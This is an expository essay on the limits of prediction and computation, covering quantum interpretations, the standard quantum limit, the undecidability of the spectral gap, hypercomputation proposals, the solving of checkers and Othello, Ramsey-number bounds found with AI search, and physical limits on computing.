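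In Bohmian mechanics, measurement results are fixed in advance, but observers cannot learn them beforehand. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì, in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, argue that this uncertainty follows from the theory itself and agrees exactly with Heisenberg's principle. An observer's instruments, notes and brain also consist of Bohmian particles. In a typical Bohmian universe, they cannot contain more information about another particle's present position than that particle's quantum state provides. The same would be true of an AI's memory. Some Bohmians have suggested that matter left over from the early universe might be an exception, which would let people predict results more accurately than quantum mechanics allows, but nobody has found any such matter.

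In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, from 1957, every possible result of a measurement occurs. When Alice measures an electron, the world divides into branches, and a different version of her sees each result. The overall process is not random, so someone who knew the quantum state of the universe could work out every branch. But that person could not tell Alice which result she will see, because there will be a version of her for each. After the measurement, a version who has not yet looked is in one particular branch, but nothing she could have known beforehand would tell her which. An AI that made the measurement would be in the same position.

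Superdeterminism rejects free choice, holding that the hidden properties of the particles are correlated with the settings that the experimenters will choose, perhaps because of a common cause in the distant past. Local instructions could then produce S = 2.83. Experimenters have tried to make this less plausible by changing how the settings are chosen. In the Big Bell Test of 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices, according to *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026). Other teams have used light from distant stars and galaxies to choose the settings. But *Addressing Local Realism through Bell Tests at Colliders* (2025) calls superdeterminism a loophole that always persists, since whatever makes the choice could also be correlated with the hidden properties.

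Many physicists object that if the correlations superdeterminism requires could arise anywhere, nobody could trust a randomized medical trial, because the coin tosses might be correlated with the patients' health. The physicist Tim Palmer defends a version of superdeterminism that he says involves no conspiracy.

Superdeterminism does not by itself imply that the hidden properties are inaccessible, so it leaves more room than the other two theories for an observer to learn about them. Someone who could read them might predict individual results. Nobody has proposed a working method, but anyone who had one could easily demonstrate it by predicting results more accurately than quantum theory does. Colbeck and Renner point out that their free-choice assumption is also testable in principle, since a device that guessed experimenters' choices in advance would refute it.

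### The standard quantum limit

Physicists have also mistaken a limit on one method of measurement for a limit set by nature. A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the halves along two arms to distant mirrors and compares them when they return. A passing wave changes the arms' lengths by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of a proton's width.

Photons arrive at random moments, which blurs the reading. A stronger beam reduces this blur but gives the mirrors larger random pushes. In 1980 Vladimir Braginsky, Yuri Vorontsov and Kip Thorne argued that the best compromise between the two effects sets a limit on sensitivity, which became known as the standard quantum limit. Ozawa writes that they based the limit on Heisenberg's trade-off between error and disturbance. *Quantum limits in interferometric measurements* notes that physicists generally regarded it as ultimate.

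The usual calculation treats the blur and the pushes as independent and adds them. Horace Yuen questioned the resulting standard quantum limit in 1983, and in 1988 Ozawa described a measurement that would beat it. Detectors later beat it with squeezed light, which has smaller random variations than usual in one property, such as the timing of its wave crests, and larger variations in another, such as its strength. With the right combination, the effect of the pushes partly cancels the blur. *Macroscopic quantum mechanics in gravitational-wave observatories and beyond* (2022) explains that, at the frequency where ordinary light just reaches the limit, suitably squeezed light can go below it by the full amount of the squeezing.

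Putting this into practice took years. Goda, Miyakawa and colleagues (2008), in *A Quantum-Enhanced Prototype Gravitational-Wave Detector*, used squeezed light to improve a prototype's sensitivity by 44 per cent at frequencies where the random arrival of photons was the main source of noise. *First demonstration of 6 dB quantum noise reduction* (2020) reported halving the size of the quantum fluctuations in a full-size observatory. Heat and vibration in the mirrors and their suspensions still kept the total noise of LIGO, the American detector, above the standard quantum limit, but in 2024 the LIGO team reported in *Science* that it had reduced the quantum part below the limit.

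Squeezed light obeys the uncertainty relation because the larger spread in one property makes up for the smaller spread in the other. A superhuman AI might find better ways to shift uncertainty into properties that a detector does not use, but it could not reduce the product of the two spreads below the minimum that Robertson proved.

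## The spectral gap, and whether physics allows more than a Turing machine

Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many single measurements, but in a system of atoms, the interactions between the atoms determine definite energies for the whole system. Even so, no general method can work out from the interactions whether a material has a spectral gap, a property that governs much of its behaviour at low temperatures. The proof builds a Turing machine into an idealized material, which makes the material as hard to predict as a computer program. Physicists and philosophers have also asked whether some physical device could compute what no program can.

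### What a spectral gap is

A material's ground state is its state of lowest energy, and its spectral gap is the extra energy needed to reach the next state up. In a gapped material, the gap stays above some fixed positive value however many atoms the material has. In a gapless material, the possible energies get closer together as the material grows, until they form a continuous range just above the ground state. Distant atoms in a gapped material are only weakly correlated. A vanishing gap marks a change of phase.

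Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can always tell gapped materials from gapless ones. Their materials are square grids of identical atoms. Each atom has the same finite number of states and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. Such a material is completely described by three finite tables of numbers, one for a single atom, one for neighbours in a row and one for neighbours in a column. For every whole number n, the paper gives a way to write tables for a material that has a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and is gapless if the machine runs forever. A program that could always recognise a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

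### How to build a Turing machine into a material

A ground state does not change with time, whereas a computation is a series of steps. Richard Feynman found a way to represent one by the other, and the proof builds on it:

1. Choose interactions whose ground state is a quantum superposition of snapshots of the whole computation, each paired with a clock reading. A state in which one snapshot does not follow from the last by the machine's rules has a higher energy.
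2. Supply the input. The number of states per atom has to stay the same for every n, so the digits of n go into one of the numbers in the tables. The machine begins with a standard quantum procedure that reads those digits and writes them on its tape.
3. Add a small energy cost to the symbol that means "halted". This cost alone is not enough, because the halting snapshot is only one of T snapshots, and the extra energy shrinks towards zero as T grows.
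4. Run many copies. Raphael Robinson designed a set of square tiles with marked edges that can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares whose sizes are all the powers of 4. Neighbouring atoms can enforce it, with one copy of the machine along an edge of each square. If the machine halts, it does so in every square that is large enough. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total cost grows without limit. If the machine never halts, the energy stays slightly below zero after a small adjustment.
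5. Combine these layers with a known gapless material, and give each atom one extra state. When all the atoms are in the extra state, the total energy is exactly 0, and mixtures cost at least 1. If the machine halts, the computing layers have too much energy to matter, so the state with energy 0 stands alone with a gap above it. If the machine runs forever, the continuous range of energies lies at the bottom.

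The theorem also has a version about proof. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, there are particular materials of this kind for which the axioms can neither prove nor refute that a gap exists. The method does not identify these materials.

### Infinite grids and finite samples

Both results concern what happens as the grid grows without limit. The energies of a finite sample come from a finite table of numbers, and a program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. The calculation may be enormous, since even a 10 × 10 grid of atoms with two states each needs a table with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, rows. The size of the calculation is a resource limit, which better methods or a quantum computer may reduce.

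*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the objection that the theorem is meaningless because every finite system is computable. The objection is fair for any one sample, but physicists usually study a large material by doing calculations on small samples and extrapolating. Some of the materials in the proof look gapless at every size up to a threshold and then have a gap of 1. No program can calculate an upper limit on the threshold from the material's description, for the same reason that no program can calculate an upper limit on every busy beaver number. So no rule for the minimum sample size can make extrapolation safe in every case.

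It may still be possible to prove that a particular material has a gap. In 1983 Duncan Haldane conjectured that a certain chain of magnetic atoms has one, and Cubitt and colleagues named this among the famous open cases. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a computer-assisted proof from OpenAI's October 2026 release that covers closed rings with any even number of atoms from 60 up. The proof guarantees a gap of only about 0.0005 times the interaction strength, whereas numerical estimates give 0.41, but any fixed positive number is enough to show a gap.

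### A single line of atoms

Lines of atoms are usually much easier to analyse than grids. Robinson's method also fails for them, because once a tile appears a second time along a line, the stretch in between can repeat forever. But Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) that the spectral gap problem is undecidable for lines too.

The chain divides into segments, each containing a copy of the machine. Each segment lowers the chain's energy slightly, but incurs a larger energy penalty if its machine runs out of room before halting. If the machine halts, the chain has its lowest energy when it is divided into many segments just long enough for the machine to halt. That energy falls without limit as the chain grows, and a continuous range of energies falls with it, so the chain is gapless. If the machine never halts, the chain has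 a gap. Some of these chains look gapped up to an uncomputably large size and then become gapless.

The bonus for a segment of w atoms is at most (1/2)^(2^w), which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸ for ten atoms. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds an arbitrarily small energy penalty for each boundary between segments. Beyond a calculable length, this penalty always exceeds the bonus. Only machines that halt within that length still affect the gap, and a finite calculation can identify them, so the problem becomes decidable. No real material matches a formula to 308 decimal places, so we can learn little about laboratory materials from these particular chains.

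Another weakness of the earlier theorems is that the gap can depend on conditions at the ends of a sample. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, defined a gap for the interior of an infinite material. They found a general algorithm whose upper bounds on this gap come as close to the true value as one likes, and proved that no algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. If a material's gap is either 0 or at least 1, the upper bounds will eventually confirm a gap of 0, but no algorithm can confirm a gap of at least 1 in general, just as no algorithm can confirm in general that a program never halts. This result is also sensitive to small changes in the interactions, and it is not known whether any family of materials stays undecidable under such changes.

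### Fluids that compute

In the early 1990s the physicist Cristopher Moore asked whether a moving fluid could carry out computations. A particle's position can encode the tape of a Turing machine, with the symbols to the left of the head as the decimal digits of one coordinate and those to the right as the digits of another. Moving the head one place makes one coordinate ten times smaller and the other ten times larger, apart from a digit that passes between them. A fluid can do this by stretching a small region in one direction and squeezing it in the other. If the flow keeps bringing the particle back to the same disc, each trip can perform one step of the machine.

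Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, built a steady flow that can simulate every Turing machine. The fluid has no viscosity and fills a curved three-dimensional space. A particle enters a chosen region if and only if the machine halts, so no program can predict the paths of all particles. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024), in *Towards a Fluid computer*, review this work along with a version in ordinary space.

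Viscosity makes the task harder. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) explains that a viscous fluid starting with the 2020 flow imitates only finitely many of the machine's steps. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025), Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues avoided the problem by using flows on which viscosity has no effect, but these exist only in certain curved spaces whose distances the construction has to alter. OpenAI's October 2026 results include a viscous fluid in a box with opposite faces joined. The fluid starts at rest, and an outside force tailored to the machine and its input steers it. Xie considers this an incremental advance, since one can choose almost any smooth flow and then solve the equations for the force that would produce it.

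All these constructions need exact positions. In a tank a metre wide, the tenth decimal digit of a particle's position corresponds to about the width of an atom, so positions in a real fluid can encode only a very short tape. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) extends the idea to a ball bouncing off fixed walls, where the same difficulty would arise. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) argues that the fluid flows do not emulate Turing machines in a stricter formal sense.

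The mathematician Terence Tao suggested using such a flow to attack the million-dollar problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. A fluid computer might build a smaller, faster copy of itself, which would build another, until the speed became infinite. AI has since helped with the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that a fluid driven by a smooth outside force can develop a singularity in finite time. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted an argument for the case without a force on 20 November, but had not yet released its key numerical calculation.

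### The physical Church–Turing thesis

A fluid or crystal that imitates a Turing machine can compute only what a Turing machine can. If someone could measure the spectral gap of an infinite crystal, the crystal would do more, because the measurement would answer a halting question. The physical Church–Turing thesis rules out any physical process that computes more than a Turing machine can.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes a bold and a modest form of the physical Church-Turing thesis. His draft abstract for *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* states the bold form, that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system does. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends the modest form, which covers only functions that something physical can compute. The blog post *On Computation* (2013) quotes his condition that a process counts as a computation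 only if a finite observer, human or otherwise, can use it to obtain the values of the function she wants.

Pruss (2022) points out that Turing machines can compute only countably many functions, so an endless series of coin tosses would almost certainly define a function that no Turing machine computes. If quantum measurements are truly random, a device that recorded their results forever would therefore contradict the bold thesis, but not the modest one, because nobody could use the device to look up the answer to a chosen question.

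Aaronson, in *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, treats the thesis as a claim about the universe that evidence could refute. Gandy's paper of 1980 gives the best-known argument for a version of it. Turing had relied on the limits of a clerk who sees a few squares at a time, but a machine can change any number of parts at once, as Rule 30 changes its cells. Gandy considered deterministic devices that work in separate steps and are built up from a limited number of kinds of parts. He added two conditions from physics:

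- The parts cannot be smaller than a certain size, so a region of fixed size can hold only finitely many arrangements of them.
- No influence travels faster than light, so what happens to a part during one step depends only on its immediate surroundings.

There are then only finitely many kinds of surroundings. A Turing machine can keep a list of what happens in each, work through the device region by region, and combine the results before the next step. Gandy proved that such a device can compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. He also showed that the conditions are needed, since relaxing them would allow devices that compute any function at all.

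His proof does not cover devices that vary continuously. It also does not apply directly to quantum systems, because one cannot list the states of entangled particles region by region.

### Why quantum computers compute nothing new

A simpler argument shows that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer. The state of n quantum bits, or qubits, is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers, and each operation changes the list by a known rule. A Turing machine can store these numbers to as many digits as it needs, apply the rules in turn and calculate the probability of each result. If the quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question correctly at least two times in three, the Turing machine can find the correct answer by choosing the more probable one.

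An ordinary computer may take extremely long to simulate a quantum computer, because describing the state of just fifty qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers in a polynomial number of steps, which no published method for ordinary computers can do. Quantum computers therefore cast doubt on the idea that a Turing machine can imitate every physical process efficiently. The physical Church–Turing thesis is unaffected because it sets no time limit, and an AI running on a quantum computer still could not decide every halting question.

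### Machines that speed up without limit

A hypothetical hypercomputer takes half a second over its first step, a quarter over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. It could test every even number against Goldbach's conjecture and switch on a lamp if it found an exception. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1936 that running through all the digits of π was medically rather than logically impossible.

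The later steps would run into physical limits. The 62nd step would have to finish before light could cross an atom. Faster steps also take more energy, and enough energy in a small space collapses into a black hole. Nobody has described a mechanism that would keep speeding up, and Gandy's conditions rule one out.

### Rotating black holes

General relativity offers a way around this, because two people who travel along different paths can experience different amounts of time. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) describes spacetimes, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, in which a computer can run at an ordinary speed for an infinite time and still send its results to an observer who waits only a finite time.

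The equations for a rotating black hole describe such a spacetime. The computer stays outside and searches forever, while the observer falls in towards a second, inner horizon and receives any signal the computer ever sends before she gets there. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) gives the example of a computer that looks for a contradiction in ZFC and sends a signal if it finds one. ZFC is inconsistent if a signal arrives, and consistent if she reaches the horizon without one. She could settle any halting question the same way, though she could not tell anyone outside the black hole.

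Her arrival at the inner horizon is the step most likely to fail. All the light that ever falls into the black hole would reach her in a finite time, with its energy increasing without limit. Physicists expect this to destroy the horizon that the equations describe for an undisturbed black hole. The strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that in any realistic spacetime, conditions at one moment determine everything that happens later. This is not true of Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, so the conjecture would rule them out. In 2017 Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk showed that its strongest form fails for rotating black holes if their exteriors are stable. A weaker form, which would still make the inner horizon singular, remains open.

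The computer also needs unlimited memory and energy, and both it and the black hole must last forever. But Stephen Hawking's calculations suggest that a black hole with the mass of the Sun would evaporate in about 10⁶⁷ years. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* treats what can be physically realized as the decisive question, and nothing known suggests that the whole arrangement is possible.

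### Infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks whose connection strengths, or weights, can be any real numbers. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if the weights are limited to fractions, and more if they aren't. For instance, if all programs are numbered, a weight could have 1 as its nth binary digit if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. The network could then determine whether a program halts by reading the corresponding digit. Chaitin's Omega would also serve as a weight.

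Setting the weight correctly would require already having the answers the network is supposed to find. The network would also have to read a digit at any depth without error, which it can't do because heat and quantum effects blur every physical quantity. Even the best atomic clocks are accurate to only about 18 decimal digits, or 60 binary digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in the 1990s that common kinds of noise leave such networks weaker than a Turing machine. The networks in today's AI systems use weights of a few bits each, so they don't gain any computing power this way.

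### Kieu's quantum algorithm

In 2001 the physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method for Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a way to tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich had completed a proof in 1970 that no program can do this.

To determine whether an equation such as x² − 2y² − 1 = 0 has a solution, Kieu proposed preparing a system, such as two beams of light containing x and y photons, whose energy is (x² − 2y² − 1)². The lowest energy is 0 exactly when the equation has a solution, as it does here with x = 3 and y = 2. To reach the state of lowest energy, called the ground state, one starts with a simple system already in its own ground state and slowly changes its interactions into the desired ones. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its ground state. Measuring the photon numbers then shows whether the lowest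 energy is 0, even though there are infinitely many pairs x and y.

Nobody has proved that the experimenter can know how slowly to change the system. The time required depends on the spectral gap during the change, and no program can calculate a sufficient time for every equation. Kieu proposed that the system has reached its ground state when one state turns up in more than half of the measurements, but Warren Smith published counterexamples in which the wrong state passes this test. Without a reliable test, a result that shows no solution may be wrong because the experimenter changed the system too fast.

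### How anyone would know

The logician Martin Davis, who helped solve Hilbert's tenth problem, called hypercomputation a myth. He pointed out that many proposals get uncomputable answers only by putting uncomputable numbers in, as the networks with real weights do. He also argued that no finite set of observations could show that a device hypercomputes. If a box answered a million halting questions correctly, an ordinary program with a list of those answers could do the same.

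The box's answers would also be hard to check. Running Antihydra could not confirm that it never halts, and if it does halt, the run might be too long for any computer to finish. A mathematician might find a proof either way, but then the proof, rather than the box, would be the reason to believe the answer.

This objection does not show that hypercomputation is impossible. No finite test proves that a calculator would multiply every pair of numbers correctly either, but people trust calculators because they understand how they work. A well-tested physical theory could similarly give good reason to trust a hypercomputer. The theory would need to have passed tests at the extreme precision, speed or duration the device relied on, and none of these proposals rests on a theory that has been tested anywhere near that far.

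If the physical Church–Turing thesis is false, the theorems about Turing machines still hold, but a physical device could solve some problem that no program can. A person could use the device just as an AI could, so the discovery would not by itself separate human from artificial minds. It would do so only if brains already used such physics, as Roger Penrose has claimed, and ordinary computers did not. The original Church–Turing thesis cannot settle whether brains use such physics, because it concerns what people can calculate by rote. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that it does not support the view that minds work by computation, and that this view is an empirical hypothesis. Even if brains did use such physics, engineers could in principle build a machine that used it too.

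## Checkers and Ramsey numbers: finite problems too large for people

The spectral gap problem is undecidable because it covers infinitely many materials. Checkers has only finitely many positions, and the guests at a party can know one another in finitely many ways. A program could eventually answer any question about them by checking every case, so no formal limit applies. But there can be too many cases for a person to check, or for all the computers on Earth, or even for any computer that physics allows.

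### How Schaeffer's team solved checkers

In a game without dice or hidden cards, such as checkers, every position has a definite value. The player to move can force a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and loses against perfect play if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. All other positions are draws.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began working on it in 1989, and Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked from both ends of the game:

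1. Starting from the end, a program found the value of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two pieces, and so on up to ten. The values at each stage follow from those already known. The finished databases cover 39 trillion positions and fit into 237 gigabytes.
2. Starting from the opening position, other programs explored lines of play until they reached a position in the databases. Players must capture whenever they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly.
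3. The forward search left out moves that could not affect the result. To show that White can at least draw, one must consider every move Black might make, but only one good reply to each. If there are b possible moves at each turn and a game lasts d turns, this can reduce the search from about b^d positions to about b^(d/2).

The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million that exist. A person looking at one position a second would need about three million years to examine as many. Resources limited the project, but less so as computers improved. The team took seven years to compute the databases for up to eight pieces, and the project stopped in 1996 because the rest was still too hard. In 2001, newer machines repeated that work in a month.

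### What a person can learn from the solution

A game is "ultra-weakly" solved if we know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is "weakly" solved if we also know a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position, and "strongly" solved if we know the value of every position. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers. Their program never loses, but the proof does not necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders.

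Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. The proof confirmed this, but it gives them little idea why checkers is a draw. A person can test the program by playing any line against it, but nobody can read the whole proof, because the stored part alone has about ten million positions, and each stands for a search of about ten million more. People have what Boudry and colleagues call representational access to the result, without much imaginative understanding.

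Unlike checkers, Hex has a short proof that the first player can always win. Two players take turns claiming cells on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. Exactly one player succeeds once the board is full, so there are no draws. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could claim any cell, ignore it, and then use that strategy, since an extra cell cannot hurt her. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, even on a board with more positions than the universe has atoms. This solution is only ultra-weak, because the proof doesn't provide the strategy, but a person can follow the argument in a minute.

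### Othello and chess

Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, to be the next popular game to be solved. Sixteen years later, Takizawa announced a weak solution in *Othello is Solved* (2023). Othello is also a draw with perfect play, as expert players had predicted.

Hiroki Takizawa first estimated the value of every Othello position with 50 empty squares, and picked a set of them that would settle the game's outcome if the estimates were right. He then did the same for positions with 36 empty squares. He ran a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, on a supercomputer to compute the exact values of this second set. Where a value differed from the estimate, he added the correct value and chose further positions to solve. The search needed far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted.

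Chess has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Chess players do not have to capture, so a game can continue for a long time with most of its 32 pieces on the board. The databases players have used since 2012 are complete only for positions with up to seven pieces. A database of 10⁴⁵ chess positions, compressed as tightly as the ones for checkers, would take about 300 trillion tonnes of silicon even if every atom stored a byte.

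A weak solution might need only a small fraction of those positions, as it did for checkers and Othello, but nobody knows how small. The theorem about chess on an n × n board does not help, because it concerns what happens as the board grows. Chess programs already play far better than any person, though not perfectly. A superhuman AI might therefore never lose a game of chess and still be unable to prove that it could not lose.

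### The party problem

How many people must be at a party to guarantee that three of them all know one another or three are all strangers? Five are not enough. If five people sit at a round table and each knows only the two sitting next to them, any three include a pair who know each other and a pair who do not.

Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Ann, one of the six, either knows at least three of the others or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows Bob, Carol and Dan. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann all know one another. Otherwise, Bob, Carol and Dan are all strangers to one another. If Ann is instead a stranger to three people, the same argument works with "knows" and "is a stranger to" exchanged.

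Mathematicians draw a point for each person and join every two points with a red line if the people know each other and a blue line if they don't. The Ramsey number R(s,t) is the smallest number of points for which every such colouring contains s points joined entirely by red lines or t points joined entirely by blue ones. The party argument proves that R(3,3) = 6. Frank Ramsey proved in 1930 that R(s,t) exists for every s and t, but his theorem does not give its value.

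Exact values soon become very hard to find. R(4,4) is 18 and R(4,5) is 25, but R(3,10) could be 40 or 41. Radziszowski still updates *Small Ramsey Numbers* (1994), his survey of the known values. His April 2026 revision puts R(5,5) between 43 and 46, and *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (2026), a paper from October, gives the same range.

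### Why nobody can check every colouring

Six points have 15 lines between them and therefore 2¹⁵ = 32,768 colourings, which a computer can check almost instantly. For 43 points there are 903 lines and about 10²⁷² colourings. Many of these differ only in the order of the points, but counting those as one reduces the total by a factor of at most 43!, or about 6 × 10⁵², which leaves more than 10²¹⁸.

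A single good colouring is enough to raise a lower bound. In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo found a colouring of 42 points in which no five are joined entirely by lines of one colour, so R(5,5) is at least 43. Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)*, replaced the computer check of his colouring with short arguments that a person can follow.

Mathematicians now know 656 such colourings of 42 points. Angeltveit and McKay (2017) explained in *R(5,5) ≤ 48* that most experts believe R(5,5) is exactly 43, because extensive computing has failed to produce a colouring of 43 points. McKay and a colleague had also shown that any colouring of 42 points missing from the list would have to be very unlike all 656. This is good evidence, but a colouring no one has thought to look for might still exist.

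To prove an upper bound, mathematicians must show that no good colouring exists, which they can do without checking every colouring. Suppose a colouring has no five points joined entirely by one colour. Choose a point and look at the points joined to it by red lines. No four of them can be joined entirely by red lines, since the chosen point would make a fifth. No five can be joined entirely by blue lines either. Since R(4,5) = 25, there are at most 24 of these points. The same argument with the colours swapped shows that at most 24 points are joined to the chosen one by blue lines. The colouring therefore has at most 49 points, so R(5,5) is at most 50.

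Doing better requires knowing what the surroundings of each point can look like. In 2016, Brendan McKay completed a list of all 352,366 ways to colour 24 points without a red group of four or a blue group of five. Angeltveit and McKay (2024), in *R(5,5) ≤ 46*, used detailed knowledge of these colourings and slightly smaller ones to prove that no good colouring of 46 points exists. They combined linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under many constraints, with computer checks of a large number of cases. The proof excludes all of the roughly 4 × 10³¹¹ colourings of 46 points without listing them.

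### Erdős's aliens

The mathematician Paul Erdős used to tell a story about these numbers, and Ronald Graham and Joel Spencer retold it in 1990. Aliens threaten to destroy the Earth in a year unless people can tell them R(5,5). Erdős thought humanity should put all its mathematicians and computers to work and would probably find the answer in time. If the aliens asked for R(6,6) instead, he thought people would have to attack first.

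His pessimism about R(6,6) still seems reasonable. The number lies between 102 and 160, and even 102 points have more than 10¹⁵⁵⁰ colourings, too many to check one by one. The approach that worked for R(5,5) is also much weaker here, because it would require a good understanding of the colourings for R(5,6), and the value of R(5,6) is itself unknown. Radziszowski's survey places it between 59 and 85.

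Erdős was talking about people with computers, so we can't infer from his story how well an AI would do. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results of October 2026 include a theorem about how fast R(s,t) grows when s and t differ. But a theorem about growth does not determine the value of a particular number such as R(5,5).

### AlphaEvolve's lower bounds

AI has made more progress on lower bounds. In March 2026 Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) reported five new ones in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, and a revision in April increased the number to nine. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. The model did not look for colourings itself but wrote programs to do so:

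1. Begin with a program that produces an empty colouring.
2. Choose one of the more successful programs so far and have the language model alter it.
3. Run the new program, which returns a colouring and, usually, a larger one that may still contain some forbidden groups.
4. If the first colouring has no forbidden groups, score the program by the number of points. Double the score if it equals the best known result and quadruple it if it beats that result. Add up to half a point if the larger colouring has few forbidden groups.
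5. Add the program to the collection and repeat.

Without the small bonus in step 4, a program that came close to a bigger colouring would score no better than one that was far from it.

Most of the gains were small. The lower bound for R(3,13) rose from 60 to 61, and the one for R(4,15) from 158 to 159. The largest increase was for R(4,19), from 213 to 219. AlphaEvolve also matched the best lower bound for every Ramsey number whose exact value is known, although for R(3,3) and R(3,4) the language model recalled the answer. The programs rarely worked for any Ramsey number other than the one they had evolved for. R(5,5) was not among the results. Nagda and colleagues point out that the method cannot prove upper bounds, because no single example can show that a colouring is impossible.

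Later that year a more mathematical approach improved on one of the nine. AlphaEvolve had raised the lower bound for R(4,20) from 234 to 237. Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252*, placed 251 points around a circle and coloured the line between two points red if the number of steps between them was one of 32 chosen numbers. Yu picked these from a set of 50 defined by the remainders that fifth powers leave when divided by 251. The pattern of colours is the same from every point, so only one point had to be checked, which took a desktop computer about a second and a half.

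AI agents now do this work without a system built for it. In *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, Cremer (2026) guided OpenAI's coding agent as it wrote and ran the searches. These raised the lower bounds for R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and for R(8,10) from 343 to 345. Separate ChatGPT sessions had already reached 344 for R(8,10) from a one-sentence request to improve the bound.

People do not have to trust the AI in any of these cases, because an ordinary program can check a finished colouring. Kejriwal (2026) did this for recent AlphaEvolve results in *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean*. If an AI found a good colouring of 43 points, a computer would only have to check 962,598 groups of five to confirm that R(5,5) is at least 44.

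### How much computing physics allows

Physicists have worked out limits on computing that apply to any machine, whatever its design. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that erased one bit for each of 10⁴⁵ chess positions would need at least 3 × 10²⁴ joules, more than 4,000 years of the world's present energy use. The Sun gives off as much in a hundredth of a second. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards.

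In 1962 Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast a computer can process information. A computer of mass m contains energy mc², and quantum theory limits how fast a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. Bremermann divided mc² by Planck's constant, which gives about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a more rigorous limit of this kind, and Seth Lloyd used it in 2000 to calculate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody expects to build such a computer, because all its mass would have to be in the form of energy, at around a billion degrees.

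In 2002 Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the visible universe and estimated that it could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. More time may not allow much more computation. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman estimated in 2004 that the accelerating expansion of the universe would prevent any civilization from ever processing more than about 10¹²⁰ bits.

| Quantity | Approximate number |
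|---|---|
| Positions searched forward to solve checkers | 10¹⁴ |
| All checkers positions | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| All Othello positions | 10²⁸ |
| All chess positions | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ |
| Most operations a one-kilogram computer could do in a second | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Most operations the visible universe could have done so far | 10¹²⁰ |
| Colourings of 43 points | 10²⁷² |
| Colourings of 102 points | 10¹⁵⁵⁰ |

Known physics therefore allows a computer that searches all of chess, although engineers may never come close to building one. A better search method would help, but it would not be essential with a big enough machine.

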